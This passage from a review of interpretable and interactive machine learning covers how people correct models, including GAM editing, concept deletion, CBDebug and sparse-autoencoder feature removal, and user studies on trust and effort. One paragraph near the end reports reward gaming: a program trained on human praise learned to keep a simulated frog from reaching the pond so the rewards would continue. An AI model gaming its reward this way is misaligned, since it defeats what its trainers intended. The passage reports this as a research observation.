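- The risk peaked at about 96°F. There was no physiological reason for it to be higher than at 95°F, so the physician drew a straight line across the peak.
- The risk dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip.
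- The risk had several small dips between 104°F and 105.5°F. The physician used a tool that makes a curve rise or stay level throughout a chosen range.

The last tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the curve closest to the original that never falls, giving more weight to ranges with more patients. For example, if three neighbouring ranges have risk scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3, with 300, 100 and 200 patients, the tool replaces the first two scores with their weighted average, 1.15, and leaves the third unchanged. The physician considered this a conservative edit because it removed dips that might cause a sick child to miss treatment. But in this example it also slightly lowers the score of the 300 patients in the first range.

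GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy, both overall and for groups such as girls or the patients in the edited range. It also shows which other characteristics are common among the affected patients, records the reason for each edit, and lets users undo it. These safeguards can reveal an edit that harms a minority, but they measure accuracy on the hospital's past records. If doctors there did delay treatment at 103°F, flattening the dip will look like a mistake even if it makes the model safer.

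Editing has an advantage over the penalty because the expert can see everything in the edited curve. Once an expert deletes the asthma curve, asthma can affect predictions only through a substitute, such as an input for asthma medication. But if the hospital retrains the model from scratch, the edit is lost, and someone has to apply it again and check that it still makes sense.

### Correcting and deleting named concepts

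People can't usefully correct how a model treats individual pixels, so some image models first convert the picture into concepts that a person can name. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One part of the model scores an image for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "lake", and a second, simple part combines the scores into an answer. If a radiologist sees that such a model has missed a lesion, they can correct the score for that concept, and the diagnosis may change from benign to malignant.

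This fixes one case at a time, and it can't fix a model that identifies the concepts correctly but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose a model calls a bird a waterbird when

2 × lake + 1 × seabird beak − 1.5

is above zero, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A gull photographed in a forest scores −0.5, so the model calls it a landbird. Both concepts are right, so there is nothing to correct. Deleting "lake" doesn't help either, because no bird can then score above −0.5 and the model calls them all landbirds. It needs retraining to rely more on the beak.

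In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) report that ordinary retraining can bring back a cue that people have removed. After people deleted background concepts from one model, retraining made two other background concepts, "water" and "bamboo", prominent.

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

1. It scores every training image for the deleted concepts.
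2. It trains a classifier to distinguish the real combinations of scores and labels from combinations with the labels shuffled. If η is the estimated probability that an image's combination is a shuffled one, the image gets a weight of η/(1 − η).
3. It adds pictures of deleted concepts to some images, mostly those with low weights, and retrains the model.

A waterbird on a lake is typical of the real data, so its η might be 0.2 and its weight 0.25. For a waterbird on grass, η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. The retrained model then learns more from the birds that are misclassified using the old cue.

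Six people each chose concepts to delete from two kinds of model: PIP-Net, which represents concepts as typical image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which represents them as phrases. They did this for the landbird and waterbird pictures and for another collection, MetaShift. The table gives average accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, where relying on the background cue causes errors.

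| | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net a little and hurt Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because Post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied little on the useful ones, whereas PIP-Net has 100 to 200. CBDebug did best in all four columns. However, its 51.9% for birds has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, so any one person's corrections could have worked much better or worse.

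Enouen and Galhotra also asked a language model to choose which of Post-hoc CBM's phrases to delete. Using the language model's choices, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to 58.3%, which is about the same as with people's choices, given the variation between sessions. Choosing deletions for the birds takes common knowledge, such as that a lake isn't part of a bird, but a language model may be much less reliable when the right deletion depends on how one hospital uses its scanners.

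On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the same automated procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on who will use the model and how much an error matters for each group.

### Deleting features inside a language model

Language models have no built-in list of concepts, but researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for candidates. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used them to correct a classifier that identified a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could predict the profession from gender alone.

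The researchers found the features that most affected the classifier's answers, read texts that activated each one, and judged whether it was relevant to the profession. They then switched off the features they judged irrelevant, such as those that responded to gendered pronouns. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from about 62% to about 88%. Retraining the classifier with those features switched off raised accuracy further, to about 93%, roughly the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

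The result is striking because the correction used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Gender and profession matched perfectly in the training data, so no one could have made the correction from the labels alone. But the researchers had created the problem and knew that gender was the cue to remove, which a real auditor usually would not know.

### Comparison with methods that need no explanations

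Developers who know which images contain a cue can correct a model without explaining it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared two such methods with three that use explanation techniques:

- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains only the last layer of a network, on data with equal numbers of each combination of class and cue.
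- **Group DRO** gives more weight during training to the combinations with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network's sensitivity to it, much as Ross penalised sensitivity to marked inputs.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** alters each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true answer has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

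The researchers deliberately made the problem hard. Most of the training sets had 800 images, only eight of which showed the rarest combination of class and cue. The table gives averages over all nine datasets and over the three with medical images. Each score gives equal weight to every combination of class and cue.

| Method | All nine datasets | Three medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 67.7% |
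| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 75.9% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 77.6% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 79.3% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally work better. But on the medical images, the best of them beat Group DRO by less than two points, and CFKD made no difference on one of the medical datasets. Most of its advantage came from simpler tasks, such as judging how bright a square is or whether a celebrity is smiling.

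CFKD also had an advantage that a hospital would not have. Its teacher, which was meant to represent a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. A hospital with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could use that network instead of correcting the faulty one. Deep feature reweighting normally uses fresh data, but here it had to reuse images that the network had often already memorised. Both researchers had worked on earlier papers about CFKD.

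The fairest comparison is between the two ClArC methods and the two methods without explanations, because all four received the same labels showing which images contained the cue. The ClArC methods did better on average. In all four, a person only identified the cue, so the comparison shows that explanation techniques can make good use of that knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person needs to read an explanation to identify the cue.

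Explanations could still help to produce those labels. Delzer and Bender grouped similar heat maps using the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, but got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly after sorting the groups by hand. With these labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on images of ovarian follicles, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

Choosing settings was also difficult because most of the validation sets contained only two images of the rarest combination, so a poor setting could look good by luck. This hurt RR-ClArC in particular because it has many settings.

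### The effort of correcting and the use of simulated users

The amount of work depends on what the person has to mark. Judging a few dozen phrases may take minutes, while outlining the irrelevant part of every X-ray could take weeks. In the plant study, one rule covered all the images because the background was always irrelevant. Such a rule would rarely work for medical images, because a shadow may be a sign of disease in one place and an ordinary rib in another. A specialist would have to mark each image separately. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many corrections a model needs before it is acceptable.

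Most of these experiments avoided that burden by simulating the user. For the clothing pictures, a program marked every misleading patch that appeared in an explanation and nothing else. For the plant images, the researchers applied the biologist's rule automatically. Simulation lets researchers repeat an experiment with little effort and see what a method can do with perfect corrections. Real users miss cues, as they did in the experiments with planted flaws, and they sometimes object to patterns that are genuine.

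Ross's coloured images suggest how a mistaken objection can slow a network's learning. The rules about the corners and the top row were both valid, but the top-row rule was probably harder to learn. When the marks ruled out the corners, the network needed more data to become accurate than it would have with no marks. The simulated users in the other experiments never made such a mistake, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what a busy doctor's corrections would achieve.

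## User studies: what happens when people correct a model

Simulated users never get tired or misunderstand the display. Real people do, and correcting a model can also change what they think of it.

### Painting corrections onto an image

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a program for designers who want a computer to respond to something in a camera's view, such as a hand. The designer paints a few pixels in one colour for "skin" and a few in another for "background". Within seconds, the program trains a model and colours the whole picture to show how the model classifies each pixel. The designer then paints over the mistakes and retrains the model. A companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), presents this loop as a general method.

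Five people, after brief training, worked on four problems until the model agreed with careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels.

| Find in the picture | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| A robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| A laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

Fails and Olsen estimate that programming such a classifier by hand could take days, weeks or months, although they didn't time any programmers. People who painted a little before checking the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot between checks. This gives some support to working in many short rounds, though five people are too few to be sure.

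The experiment is better evidence for interaction than for interpretability. Users saw the model's answers but not how it reached them. They could still correct the answers because anyone can see whether part of a picture is a hand. If the model had relied on a spurious cue that gave the right answer in every training picture, users would have had no errors to paint over.

People who paint pixels are supplying labels. *Power to the People*, a review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), reports that people often want to do more than that. In one study it describes, researchers showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. The participants made about 500 suggestions, including using different features and giving some features more or less weight.

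### Removing words over several rounds

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, also tested whether people with no training in machine learning could repair the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Ten online workers each read explanations of the classifier's predictions for ten messages and marked words that it should ignore. The researchers retrained a separate classifier for each worker, then gave each of these ten classifiers to five new workers. This second round produced 50 classifiers, and a third produced 250.

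Average accuracy on the religious and atheist websites rose over the rounds, although the workers didn't know this test existed. A round took each worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed about 11 minutes of human work. The workers also agreed fairly well on which words to delete. They deleted about 200 words on average, and 174 words were each deleted by at least half of the workers.

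This experiment closely matches the argument from correction, because people used what they knew about words to fix a fault that didn't show in the held-out score. But it was a favourable case, since the irrelevant word was easy to recognise and deleting a word from this kind of classifier removes its effect completely. The researchers didn't test whether 11 minutes of labelling web pages would have helped as much.

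### Explanations that people can edit

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. It shows which words led to each prediction, along with a bar for every word the classifier uses. Users can label messages, add or remove words, drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance, and undo changes to the words.

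The study had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that only let them label messages. Both groups started with a classifier trained on ten messages and had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. The scores below are F1, the measure used for the sleep scorers.

| Average result | Labels only | Editable explanations |
|---|---|---|
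| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | none | 61 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the short word lists participants worked with, each action by the group with explanations improved the classifier about twice as much as each action by the group without them. But the best classifiers came from the group without explanations, after the researchers retrained them on every word in the labelled messages. EluciDebug starts with only ten words, partly to avoid overwhelming its users, so keeping the model readable may have made it somewhat less accurate.

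The better method depends on how long each label takes. The group that could only label did about one message every ten seconds. A specialist who needs five minutes to judge a medical record could label only six in half an hour, so editing a word list might be a much better use of that time. When Kulesza and colleagues compared the two groups after equal numbers of actions, the group that could only label never did better.

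The 52% gain in understanding is harder to interpret. Participants had to explain how a similar classifier would sort new messages, and only those who had used the full program could consult a display of its important words during the test. Part of the gain therefore shows that people can read the display, which is useful but isn't the same as learning how the classifier works. Neither group understood well that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions.

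EluciDebug's users could both see explanations and edit words, so the study can't show which helped. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two. In that study, 180 online participants each reviewed 20 emails that a model had classified as being about hockey or baseball, with about 76% accuracy. A third of the participants could correct or confirm the label, a third could suggest three useful words per email, and a third couldn't give the model feedback. Half of each group saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction.

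The researchers applied the corrections after the study. Labels raised average accuracy to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%, although suggesting 60 words is more work than checking 20 labels. Seeing the explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Explanations may matter much more for removing spurious cues than for adding knowledge, which would reconcile this result with the LIME experiment. A person who knows sport can suggest "puck" as a sign of hockey without knowing which words the model already uses, but wouldn't think to tell the model to ignore "Posting" without first seeing that it relied on that word.

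### Control without understanding

People may also accept a model more readily if they can overrule it, even when nobody explains it to them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They had to choose between those forecasts and their own, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how many chose the model in a laboratory study of 288 people and an online study of 816.

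| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

Participants who could change the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles were about as likely to use it as those who could change them by up to ten, even though a two-percentile change hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also earned larger bonuses, mainly because more of them used the model.

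The adjustments didn't help much. In a third study, with 818 people, those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who could adjust them freely were off by 20.3, and people who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5. Participants chose among these methods, so the groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

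Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may be a mistake when people have important information that the model lacks. The suppliers who improved their credit decisions with a slider may have had such information, since they dealt with their customers directly.

These results weaken the argument from adoption, because people became willing to use a model without learning anything about how it worked. They also don't support the argument from correction. Changing a forecast didn't change the model, so it would have made the same mistake on the next similar student. Letting people make small changes to forecasts could also lead them to use a bad model more. Doctors might have been happier with Epic's sepsis alerts if they could have slightly adjusted the scores, but the model would still have missed most sepsis cases.

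### Why correcting a model can raise or lower trust

In the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, explanations of the weak classifier made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to respond had the opposite effect. People who saw explanations but couldn't respond therefore had the worst experience. The two effects seem to have been separate, since the researchers found no significant evidence that being able to respond helped people more when they saw explanations. Participants' comments suggest that the model's poor choice of words annoyed them more than being unable to fix it.

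The researchers repeated the experiment with another 180 people and a classifier that was 94% accurate. Frustration was lower overall and no longer depended on explanations or feedback. But among people who saw no explanation, those who had to suggest words trusted the model less than those who didn't. In both experiments, nearly everyone wanted to be able to give feedback. American physicians similarly put a way to report problems at the top of their list.

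In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) had people work with a simulated system for detecting faces in pictures. Participants who gave corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved in response.

These findings can all be true, partly because the studies asked different questions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a model and their own forecasts. Someone can think poorly of a model and still choose it over working alone if they are allowed to adjust it.

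Correcting a model also makes people look for its errors. In the email experiments, every participant, including those who couldn't respond to the model, had to tell the researchers the right label for each message. All the groups were therefore checking the model's work, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of being able to respond. In the face detection study, the search for errors may itself have lowered people's opinion of the system. With the weak email classifier, people who suggested words rated the model's accuracy lower than people who couldn't respond did, even though they trusted it more, which fits this explanation.

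Finally, the email participants judged the model without ever seeing an updated version. The researchers told them that it would learn from their corrections later. Even among those who gave the weak classifier no feedback, 47% thought it would do better on new emails. People who watch a system after correcting it can be disappointed, especially if it repeats a mistake they have just pointed out. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect.

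No single experiment has varied all of these factors, so this account is plausible but unproven. Lower trust could also help if a model is often wrong, because a doctor who has corrected it many times may check its advice more carefully. The ratings in these studies don't show whether people checked more carefully.

### Mistaken and inconsistent corrections

People make mistakes even when they only have to supply labels. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled most accurately when the program showed them relevant context and its prediction, but not its uncertainty. Showing the prediction is risky because a person who defers to it will confirm the model's errors and feed them back into training.

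Richer corrections bring other difficulties. In a study of a text classifier that used thousands of words, most participants made it significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into obstacles, including trouble choosing which words to adjust and understanding why changing one word altered predictions for seemingly unrelated messages. Letting people undo changes can help. In a study of an image search tool, people who could return to earlier versions of their model built better models in the same amount of time.

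Some errors in people's feedback are systematic. For example, people who train a program by rewarding its actions tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose someone gives a simulated frog one point for each good move towards a pond, and the exercise ends when the frog gets there. A program that maximises the frog's total points will learn to keep it out of the water, because arriving stops the rewards. Researchers observed this behaviour and had to redesign the training method.

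Fatigue also affects the quality of corrections. When a robot learning from people asked them a constant stream of questions, they found it annoying, and some reported that they would "turn their brain off". This kind of active learning assumes that people answer every question equally well. Participants preferred to decide when the robot could ask questions, and it learned just as fast that way.

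A model corrected by one person can also come to reflect that person's opinions. This is desirable in a program that sorts the person's own email, but a problem in a hospital model that many doctors share. Combining several people's corrections can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. If each of three experts has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a genuine cue, and they err independently, a majority will reject it only 10.4% of the time. But this takes three times as many expert hours, and it won't correct a mistaken belief that all three learned in medical school.

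Models can also influence the people who correct them. Music students who trained a program to turn gestures into sounds sometimes changed their goals to suit what it could learn. This does little harm when composing music, but a doctor who gradually adopts a model's criteria for pneumonia can no longer check its diagnoses independently.

### Experts' time and corrections in ordinary language

Most participants in the email and forecasting experiments were online workers or other members of the public. Dietvorst and colleagues say a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative. Experts know more about what a model should do, but they have less time and may be less willing to give up their own judgment.

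Amershi and colleagues describe a project that shows how much time expert corrections can take. Machine learning specialists were grouping proteins by structure for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists criticised the latest grouping in ordinary language, with comments such as that two proteins belonged in different groups or that a group was too small. The specialists then spent the time until the next meeting adjusting the program to address these criticisms. The delays were so frustrating that the specialists developed new methods that let people explore many groupings in one sitting.

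A language model could now do some of that translation, so experts wouldn't have to learn a special tool. But a comment such as "this group is too small" doesn't specify which proteins to add, and a program could enlarge the group in ways the biochemist would reject. The expert would still need to see what had changed and check it on cases that nobody had discussed. A fair test would have one group of experts use this kind of system while another group spent the same number of hours labeling cases, then compare the two resulting models on data from a new site.
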